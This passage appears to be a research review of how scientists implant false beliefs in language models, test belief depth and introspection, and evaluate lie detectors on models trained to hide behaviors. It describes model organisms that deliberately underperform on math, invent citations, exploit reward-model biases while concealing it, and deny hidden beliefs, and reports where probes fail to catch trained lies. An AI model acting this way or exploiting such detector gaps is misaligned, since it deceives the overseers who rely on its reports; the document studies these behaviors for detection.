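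These failed edits do not show that the model ignores its beliefs about its position, because they aimed to change the action directly and the probe at these tokens measured decisiveness. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work. The model may have worked out the original action again from the rest of the prompt and reasoning, which it could still read.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to change models' beliefs about hidden information in games, such as an opponent's card, by pushing activations along the directions of probes for that information. In simple two-player games, this moved the models' choices toward those that suited the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in a version of poker, the rate was about 50%. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the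 models' choices much more, but did not consistently earn them more points.

Arghal and colleagues came closest to testing beliefs about position. They copied activations into the original run from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else in the grid. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers, either at the grid's tokens or just before the action, changed it every time. But copying all layers at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying them just before the action largely carries over the other run's choice. The information that guides the action is probably spread over several layers, so a failed edit to one layer is weak evidence that the model does not use what a probe decodes from that layer.

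## Testing whether a model believes an implanted fact

In the grid world, researchers had to infer both the model's beliefs and its goals, and a mistake about either could make the model seem to act against its beliefs. Researchers who implant a false fact know what they put in and can compare the altered model with the original. If the altered model recommends baking a cake at 450°F, the figure almost certainly came from the implanted fact, because the usual temperature is about 350°F. They still have to find out whether the model believes the fact or only repeats it. This also matters for testing lie detectors, because a model that denies the implanted fact is lying only if it believes the fact.

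In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, including the one about cakes, and tested how closely each resembled ordinary knowledge. They compared results from answers, behavior and activations but did not combine them into one estimate. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with one fact implanted at a time.

### Three ways to implant a fact

The simplest way to implant a fact is to state it in the instructions at the start of a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive versions of these instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the implanted fact is lost once the prompt is removed.

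The researchers edited the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, which treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which the activations for a subject retrieve a fact about it. In the cake example, AlphaEdit finds a layer that links cake baking to 350°F and adjusts its weights so that the same activations retrieve 450°F. It limits the adjustment to directions that have little effect on other text. Each edit covers one short sentence, so the researchers had to split longer descriptions into many small claims.

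Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on invented texts that present the fact as true. The researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which professional bakers use 450°F. They had a language model turn it into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, and finetuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, along with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to bring up baking temperatures in unrelated conversations.

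When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but used the fact much less in indirect reasoning.

They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which the model's original training data ends.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
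| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The cake fact counts as egregious. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well document training worked.

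### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They divide it into generality, robustness and similarity of internal representation.

Generality means the model uses the implanted fact when nobody has asked about it. The tests include downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and questions about causal implications, such as temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery. They also include Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several assumptions. For example, the model might estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Claude judged whether each response fit the implanted fact or the true one.

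Prompted and document-trained models usually acted on the implanted fact, though less so in downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. Edited models mostly did not. An edit often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others.

These rates leave out ambiguous responses. If 45 of 100 responses fit the implanted fact, 15 fit the true one and 40 are unclear, the rate is 75%. A high rate therefore shows that most of the clear responses fit the implanted fact, but not how many responses were clear. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the document-trained model declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50%.

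To test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact in a four-turn debate.

Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. When told to doubt its training, the document-trained model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had failed. When asked to correct another model's account of the vote, the document-trained model objected to a minor point about a six-week abortion ban and repeated the wrong result. The prompted model corrected the result. In debates, document-trained models generally defended the implanted facts, while prompted models often gave them up.

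Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suspect that training has not taught models to question what they already treat as true.

Detailed evidence had a larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true fact, document-trained models relied on the implanted one much less. But for most classes of facts, a search result supporting the false fact affected the original model about as much. The test therefore partly measures how far models defer to search results, whatever they believed beforehand.

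To test how the model represented the implanted facts internally, the researchers trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to those facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the corresponding real fact as false. Both prompting and document training usually succeeded, except with the most blatantly false facts.

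A standard probe might overlook some difference between implanted facts and ordinary knowledge, so Slocum and colleagues also trained adversarial probes to find one. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most implanted falsehoods as false. But for document training, they missed all the false facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

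| Method | Use in other tasks | Response to challenge | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually uses the fact | Often abandons it | Usually reads "true" | Reads "false" |
| Weight editing | Seldom uses it | Seldom defends it | Seldom reads "true" | Reads "false" |
| Document training | Usually uses it | Usually defends it, unless egregious | Usually reads "true", unless egregious | Reads "true" only for the most plausible facts |

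### Conflicts between the channels

A model given a fact in its prompt may act on it, for example by writing an oven program that uses 450°F, and a standard probe may classify the fact as true. Yet the model drops the fact when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that its underlying belief never changed.

The activations and the answers conflict less than this suggests, because they shifted together when the context changed. When the prompt told the model to doubt its training, the standard probe's readings moved back toward the true fact, and they moved more for prompted models than for document-trained ones. A probe that reads the implanted fact as true in an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model will maintain it when challenged.

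A model trained on documents that stated an inverse-cube law of gravity treated the law inconsistently. Under this false law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than the actual quarter. The model applied the implanted law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

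The request to find an error may have helped by implying that the text contained one, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of request failed to dislodge more plausible facts such as the Kansas result. Document training probably added the inverse-cube law without removing the inverse-square law, which appears throughout physics texts, and the task then determined which law the model used. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, the model did not fully believe either law.

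The two kinds of probes give conflicting results because they test different things. A standard probe tests whether an implanted fact resembles ordinary truths along a direction that separates them from ordinary falsehoods. An adversarial probe looks for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths and still works on other topics. Slocum and colleagues interpret a probe's correctly classifying an implanted falsehood as a sign that the model still "knows" the truth, and its classifying the falsehood as true as a sign of real belief.

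An adversarial probe's failure is stronger evidence than its success. If it fails, no probe of that type at that layer can distinguish the implanted fact from ordinary knowledge. If it succeeds, it may have detected a trace of the training instead of disbelief. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and one adversarial probe relied partly on features for what is normal or conventional. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such traces. When the researchers left them out of the probe's training, the probe detected more of the falsehoods dated before the cutoff, so training on the documents does leave traces unrelated to truth.

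### Belief and pretending

A model can also pass many belief tests by pretending to hold the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* examines four tests from an earlier study of synthetic documents: two kinds of multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a choice between the true and false versions of a fact. When prompted to pretend that honey spoils quickly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four tests. It scored close to 100% when also told that it had been fine-tuned on something false.

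When Slocum and colleagues tried a similar prompt, the pretending model did badly once they told it to scrutinize its beliefs. Their instruction also asked what the model "actually" believed, which may have overridden the request to pretend. A test can distinguish belief from pretending only if it gives the model a reason to stop pretending.

Possible harm to the user could be such a reason. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes an attempt to implant the claim that bleach is a good sports drink and then test the model with questions from users who planned to drink it. A model that believed the claim should recommend bleach, and one that was pretending should warn them. No version of the model endorsed bleach more than 20% of the time, and the pretending model did so most often. The implant probably failed, because the document-trained model also did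 poorly on easier questions about bleach. Slocum and colleagues got the expected result with other facts. When a false answer would cause harm, pretending models gave it much less often than document-trained ones, at least for subtle facts and those dated before the cutoff.

Their training experiments also suggest that a model trained on the documents is doing more than playing a role. Adding a notice to every document that its contents were false weakened the model's belief only in the egregious facts. But when they trained the model on conversations that included instructions to pretend, it did not act on the facts after they removed the instructions.

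### Whether to reduce three results to one number

Suppose that one model scores 90 for generality, 15 for robustness and 75 for representation, while another scores 60 on all three. Both average 60, but they would behave very differently. The first would nearly always give 450°F in a recipe and then retract that temperature if the user objected, whereas the second would be unreliable in every setting.

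The average also depends on choices that have little to do with the model, such as which probe is used. If an adversarial probe gave the first model 15 for representation, instead of the 75 that the standard probe gave, the model's average would fall from 60 to 40.

Smolin and Wilder could justify a single number because it predicted decisions they had left out. By the same test, a single score for belief depth is reasonable if some of the measures predict the others. They roughly do for plausible facts that a model learned from documents, because the model uses, defends and represents these facts much like ordinary knowledge. But prompted models score high on generality and low on robustness, so a formula fitted to document-trained models would overestimate how firmly prompted models hold their facts.

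It is therefore better to report the three results separately and combine them only for a particular use. If researchers want to see how a model acts in a staged situation where nobody will question the implanted fact, generality matters most. If the model will reason at length or search the web, the lowest score is a better guide than the mean, because high scores on the other two measures can't make up for low robustness.

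### Training a model to pass a belief test

Document training requires a separate run for each fact, and it can disturb other beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while versions trained on documents about one false fact gave it an average of 0.343. Researchers who implant a fact this way may therefore not know what else they changed.

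Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came after a tag containing a fact that the document assumed was true. They then tested the model on facts that were not in its training data, and counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

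The 0.86 figure is favorable because the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets and 0.76 on the researchers' own test facts. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but on at most 20% when responses that cited the prompt did not count. Citing the prompt shows that the model was not treating the fact as something it had known all along, but it does not prove disbelief, since people can believe something and still name where they read it.

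Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, to discourage these citations. A response earned a reward if another language model judged that the response acted on the false fact and never named the prompt as the source. A model can earn the same reward whether it comes to treat the fact as true or continues to follow the prompt without mentioning it.

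Suppose that, before this training, 80% of responses from a model that believes a fact pass the test, compared with 10% from a model that merely follows the prompt. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises an even prior to 89%. If training teaches models to hide the source, the rates might become 95% and 80%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and a pass raises the same prior only to 54%. The pass rate has gone up for both kinds of model, but a pass is now much weaker evidence of belief. (These rates are invented.)

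In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model wrote almost no reasoning and so had little chance to mention the prompt.

The version they kept also cited the prompt less than the version without reinforcement learning on kinds of questions that the reward had not covered. Its advantage was smaller when a user objected twice, which the reward also had not covered. It maintained the fact in 55% of these conversations, compared with 47% for the version without reinforcement learning.

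### Looking for signs of disbelief in the activations

The reward depended only on text, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations, which they had not trained against. They used a Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations from an intermediate layer into words. For each layer ℓ, the lens has a matrix J that approximates how changes in that layer's vector **h** affect the final layer. The model's usual output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

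token scores = output step(J_ℓ **h**_ℓ)

High-scoring tokens indicate what the activations would push the model toward saying, even if it never says it. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms for falsity and confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count across the middle layers, measured just after the model reads the fact in its prompt.

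| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The absence of words about falsity is evidence against the explanation that the tag-trained model still represented the facts as false and had only learned to conceal this. Lenses fitted separately on each trained model gave nearly the same results as the lens fitted on the original model, which suggests that training had not changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer worked.

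The low count of falsity words is weaker evidence that the model believes the facts. When Sutradhar and Roger put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training therefore made falsity words rarer for false statements in the prompt generally, although the count fell almost to zero only inside the tag. The model may have become less inclined to assess statements in its prompt. A model that follows the tag without assessing its contents would produce few falsity words even if it didn't believe the facts.

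The lens also can't show whether reinforcement learning deepened the belief, because the count was already near zero before that stage and had almost no room to fall. Although the reward did not measure activations, reinforcement learning can still affect them by changing the weights that produce them.

Sutradhar and Roger compared the falsity count for 80 facts with how often each model maintained them after two objections. The original model had the highest count and maintained false facts in only 0.6% of conversations. Within the tag-trained model, however, the count separated the facts the model never maintained from the rest only about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.47). After reinforcement learning the AUROC was 0.79, so a higher count did help identify the facts the model never maintained.

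## Checking what models say about themselves against their activations

When researchers implant a fact about ovens in a model, they can compare its answers with what they implanted. The model's statements about itself are harder to check. When it says that it is content, or that it is not conscious, its words may depend on its internal state, or it may be repeating what such statements usually sound like. If it would say the same thing whatever its state, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about that state.

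Introspection is the ability to learn about one's own mental states from the inside. Its important feature for self-report is privileged access, which means that the model can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not.

### Predicting one's own behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised an early test of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. A model that has such access should predict its own behavior better than another model trained on the same examples of that behavior.

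The researchers asked models about hypothetical prompts. For instance, a model had to give the second character of the output it would produce if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it actually continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself and GPT-4o on the same questions about Llama, then tested both on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Neither model could reason in writing before answering.

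Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. When both models predicted GPT-4o's behavior, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, so it was not simply relying on memorized facts about how it used to behave.

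They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out "Fuji" internally and then extracting the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the hypothetical output was long. When the models had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer.

The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to honesty, whether the model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Even where self-simulation works, it saves an investigator little work, because they can run the model on the prompt and see the answer directly.

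Privileged access also seems to vary by subject. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Ratings of emotive states

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probe readings of the same states. The main model, Llama 3.2 3B, held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as meal planning. At every turn, Martorell used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9.

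The model kept giving the same few numbers, so Martorell calculated an average from the probabilities it assigned to all ten digits:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8 at one turn, and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 at a later one. Its most likely answer would be 7 both times, but its probability-weighted average rating would rise from 7.2 to 7.4.

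To build the probe for wellbeing, Martorell had the model answer neutral questions under instructions that made it sad or happy, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Martorell applied the probe to the model's last reply in each conversation, before the rating question appeared. The readings explained from 12% (for focus) to 54% (for interest) of the variance in the ratings. Random directions in the 3-billion-parameter model explained 3% to 11%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe result was about 93%.

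Martorell also shifted the activations along each probe's direction. The ratings for all four states moved the expected way. Over the full range of shifts, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus moved by 1.5 to 3.2 points, and those for impulsivity moved by less.

Martorell found a clear link between the probe's readings and the model's ratings of itself at the first turn for every state except focus, so the link did not arise only because both drifted together over the conversations. The rating question also cannot have produced the state that the probe measured, because the reading came before the question.

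The steering result shows that a large change to the activations can change the rating. The smaller changes that occur in ordinary conversation may affect it much less.

The correlations could also arise because a cheerful conversation raises both the probe reading and the rating, since a language model predicts a higher rating after cheerful text. To test whether the model has privileged access to its own states, researchers could have a different model read the transcript and predict the rating. If those predictions matched the probe just as well, researchers would learn nothing from the first model's ratings that they couldn't infer from the transcript.

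### Denials of sentience

*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* uses activations to check whether models are sincere when they deny being conscious. Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters answered about 130 questions on subjective experience. They consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied having it themselves. Three kinds of classifiers, trained to detect what a model believes rather than what it says, gave no evidence that the denials were untruthful.

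The classifiers' agreement with the models' denials counts against one specific hypothesis, which earlier work had suggested, that the models internally represent themselves as sentient but say otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the classifiers would have exposed an insincere denial. If they agreed with 95% of sincere denials and 70% of insincere ones, their agreement would favor sincerity by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Nobody can measure these rates directly, because no models are known to believe they are sentient and deny it. Researchers have to train such classifiers on other subjects and hope that they transfer.

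The agreement also doesn't show whether the models are sentient. A model may have learned from its training that language models are not conscious, and its answer and activations would then both reflect that belief, even if it is false. Within the Qwen family, larger models denied sentience more confidently, which could be due to better self-knowledge or to having learned the expected answer better.

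### Reports that the input could explain

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that several apparent successes at introspection never required a model to consult its internal state. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues took sentences describing actions, some of them unethical, and sorted them into two groups using a probe trained to detect ethical violations from the model's activations. They showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to label the rest. The model did well, but it could have succeeded just by judging whether each action was ethical.

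Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another version of the task, the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations. A classifier given only the word vectors entering the network did at least as well there as the model.

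Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of belief by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models text that contradicted something they had learned, such as a statement that Rome is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the activations to calculate how strongly the model favored each answer, sorted the results into three classes and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the initial word vectors for "France" and "Rome", which contain no sign of the conflict. The classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models' own predictions. How common the names are in training data may be enough to predict which answer the model favors.

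The shuffled-label result doesn't rule out all self-access, since a model might have access to states it regularly uses, like its confidence in an answer, without being able to report its position along an arbitrary direction. But anyone who wants to treat the report as evidence has to justify doing so, and in these experiments a classifier without access to the model's internal state did as well or better.

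### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed an experiment in which a model can't infer the answer from its input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he describes adding an activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations while asking the model about its mental state. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), the models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injected concept.

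Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment requires privileged access, but they question what the models detect. When every trial is either normal or injected, the reports "something injected a thought" and "something is odd" are correct on the same trials. They therefore added trials that left the activations untouched but used a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept.

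Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on normal trials and detected some real injections, the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude. But they also reported injections when the prompt was strange but nothing had been injected. When the models could also answer "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

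Other tests of open models support the same conclusion. *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. He also examined how accurate answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that the other explanations account for enough of the apparent self-access to undermine the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers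 can examine in this way. Shiller argues that those developers must now show that their models differ from the open ones.

Singh and colleagues say that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect injections reliably without introspecting.

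This last condition is stricter than necessary for estimating beliefs. A self-report only has to vary with the belief, however the model produces it, so an investigator could use the rule's output as evidence if its error rates were known. Privileged access matters more, because without it an observer could get the same information elsewhere. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition and still fail this one.

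### Training models to report what they have learned

These objections concern what models can do without special training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe themselves. They made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B and gave most of them a single known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the versions, to make each version describe its own habit when asked a general question about unusual behavior. Further training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

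Every version gets the same questions, so the wording cannot reveal the habit, and a correct answer has to depend on the version's weights. The labeling experiments never established that dependence. The adapter could still use a shortcut, because a model that brings up tidal pools everywhere may also mention them while describing itself, and the adapter would only need to build on that mention. Shenoy and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts, for instance by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data for the habits.

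AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. In a test of the adapter on AuditBench, an AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that read the models' internals.

The reports left out important parts of what the models had learned. One model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. For nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code, the reports produced with the adapter could reveal that a model no longer refused such requests, but they did not mention the code.

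The adapter is also less effective for behavior the model already had before adapter training began. In tests of two behaviors, models described the behavior in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers added it after training the adapter. The rates were 8% and 10% when the model used to train the adapter already had the behavior. Without an adapter, both models always denied the behavior.

The adapter helped larger models more. Accuracy on new habits of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

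### Whether a trained report is a separate channel

As with a probe, researchers train an introspection adapter on labeled examples and need access to the model's weights to use it. The adapter also changes the model, so its output doesn't count as the original model's own statements, and the original model may still deny the behavior.

Natural language autoencoders are a clearer case of a probe that outputs text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into a text description and another copy to reconstruct the vector from that text. The model under study does not answer any question. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

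MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes such outside explainers from methods in which the model interprets itself. An introspection adapter is the second kind, because the altered model answers using its own layers. The model may therefore use information that a linear probe at one layer would miss.

Despite this difference, an adapter and a probe could make the same errors. If both were trained on the same versions of a model, both could learn to recognize traces of the fine-tuning instead of the behavior. Researchers would have to measure how often the two are wrong together on models that neither was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter to report habits, so researchers would also need new training examples to use one for beliefs. They could get the labels from models with different implanted facts.

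For now, it makes sense to treat the adapter's report as evidence from the weights and activations, and to record the unaltered model's answer separately. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, so their denials are almost no evidence, and an estimate has to rely mostly on the adapter's report.

How much evidence an adapter provides depends on its false-alarm rate. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models trained to underperform deliberately, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, the models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. One such response has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and would raise a 10% prior to 19%. A second would multiply the odds by less than another 2.1, because answers from the same model with the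 same adapter are likely to share mistakes.

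## Lie detectors tested on models trained to hide a belief

A lie detector estimates which of a model's statements the model believes to be false. It works with the statements the model already makes, whereas an introspection adapter alters the model so that it describes itself more truthfully. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors, first on models following a prompt to lie and then on models trained to hide a belief. They scored each detector separately and did not combine them.

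### Thirteen models with something to hide

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behavior so they can test detection methods on it. Cooney and colleagues designed seven hidden behaviors and trained each into two open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently enough, leaving 13.

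| Type | Hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Female user | Assumes that the user is a woman |
| Male user | Assumes that the user is a man |
| Animal welfare | Dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes |
| Selective praise | Praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically but gives everyone else balanced feedback |
| Invented citations | Makes up academic references in answers about AI safety |
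| Self-promotion | Subtly presents itself as better than other models |
| Weak math | Gets math questions wrong on purpose if they are in English |

The researchers wrote instructions telling the original model to think about the hidden behavior in its reasoning and deny it in its answers. They collected its responses to about 2,000 questions under these instructions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the responses with the instructions removed. This taught the model to behave the same way without the instructions. Because it learned from prompted lies, its own lies may still resemble them, and lies that emerge in some other way during training could look different inside the model.

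Each test set mixes questions about the hidden behavior with control questions that the model has no reason to lie about. For example, a model that hides the user's gender is asked whether it knows the user's gender, age or hair color. It says no each time, but only the denial about gender is a lie.

### Checking that the denials are lies

A model trained to deny something might come to believe the denial, or might produce it as a reflex. To exclude such cases, the researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning text clearly showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on such text, so that reasoning could be a reflex too.

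They therefore gave the models new kinds of tasks that involve the belief without asking about it, such as the French translation about the bakery. The Qwen 3.5 models assumed the right gender in 60% of these tasks and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. A model can often give a good answer without considering gender, so we should not expect a perfect score. An earlier model organism that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

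One of the new tasks for the math models was a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised a math problem in words. On average, these models reasoned about underperforming in 94% of such tasks. This figure still depends on the reasoning text, whereas in the gender tasks the answer itself can reveal the belief.

### Four detectors

The first detector uses GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge. The judge reads the conversation, including the reasoning text but not the instructions at the start, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

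A statement probe reads the activations while the model answers, scores every token of the answer and averages the scores. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive.

Cooney and colleagues developed the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's answer to that question. They trained it on conversations in which a model told the truth or lied about which country a city is in. After lying, the model sometimes confessed and sometimes denied having lied. Because "no" could follow either a lie or an honest answer, the probe could not learn to detect lies from that word alone.

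The last detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, it records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a logistic regression turns the 50 differences into a score. This detector comes closest to a behavioral test, because it checks whether lying affects answers to other questions.

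The researchers trained both probes and the classifier separately for each model they tested. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of responses to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

### Results on prompted lies

For prompted lies, the researchers asked 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions. They wrote 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

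All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. For the judge, part of this trend probably comes from the reasoning text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, two older models that do not reason at length before answering. Without that text, a judge that detects a wrong answer has little evidence of whether the model lied or made a mistake.

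### Results on trained lies

On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that do not read the reasoning text did much worse. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Statement probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

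The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82.

The exact size of these drops is uncertain. The study describes the prompted figures as results for the same models, but it separately reports figures for the two original Qwen models of 0.95 and 0.84 for the statement probe, 0.93 and 0.88 for the "Did you lie?" probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions. All three detectors clearly got worse whichever figures are right.

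To test whether training had caused the detectors to fail, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen 3.5 27B with the instructions about the user's gender. The statement probe and the unrelated questions also failed on the prompted model, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained gender models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

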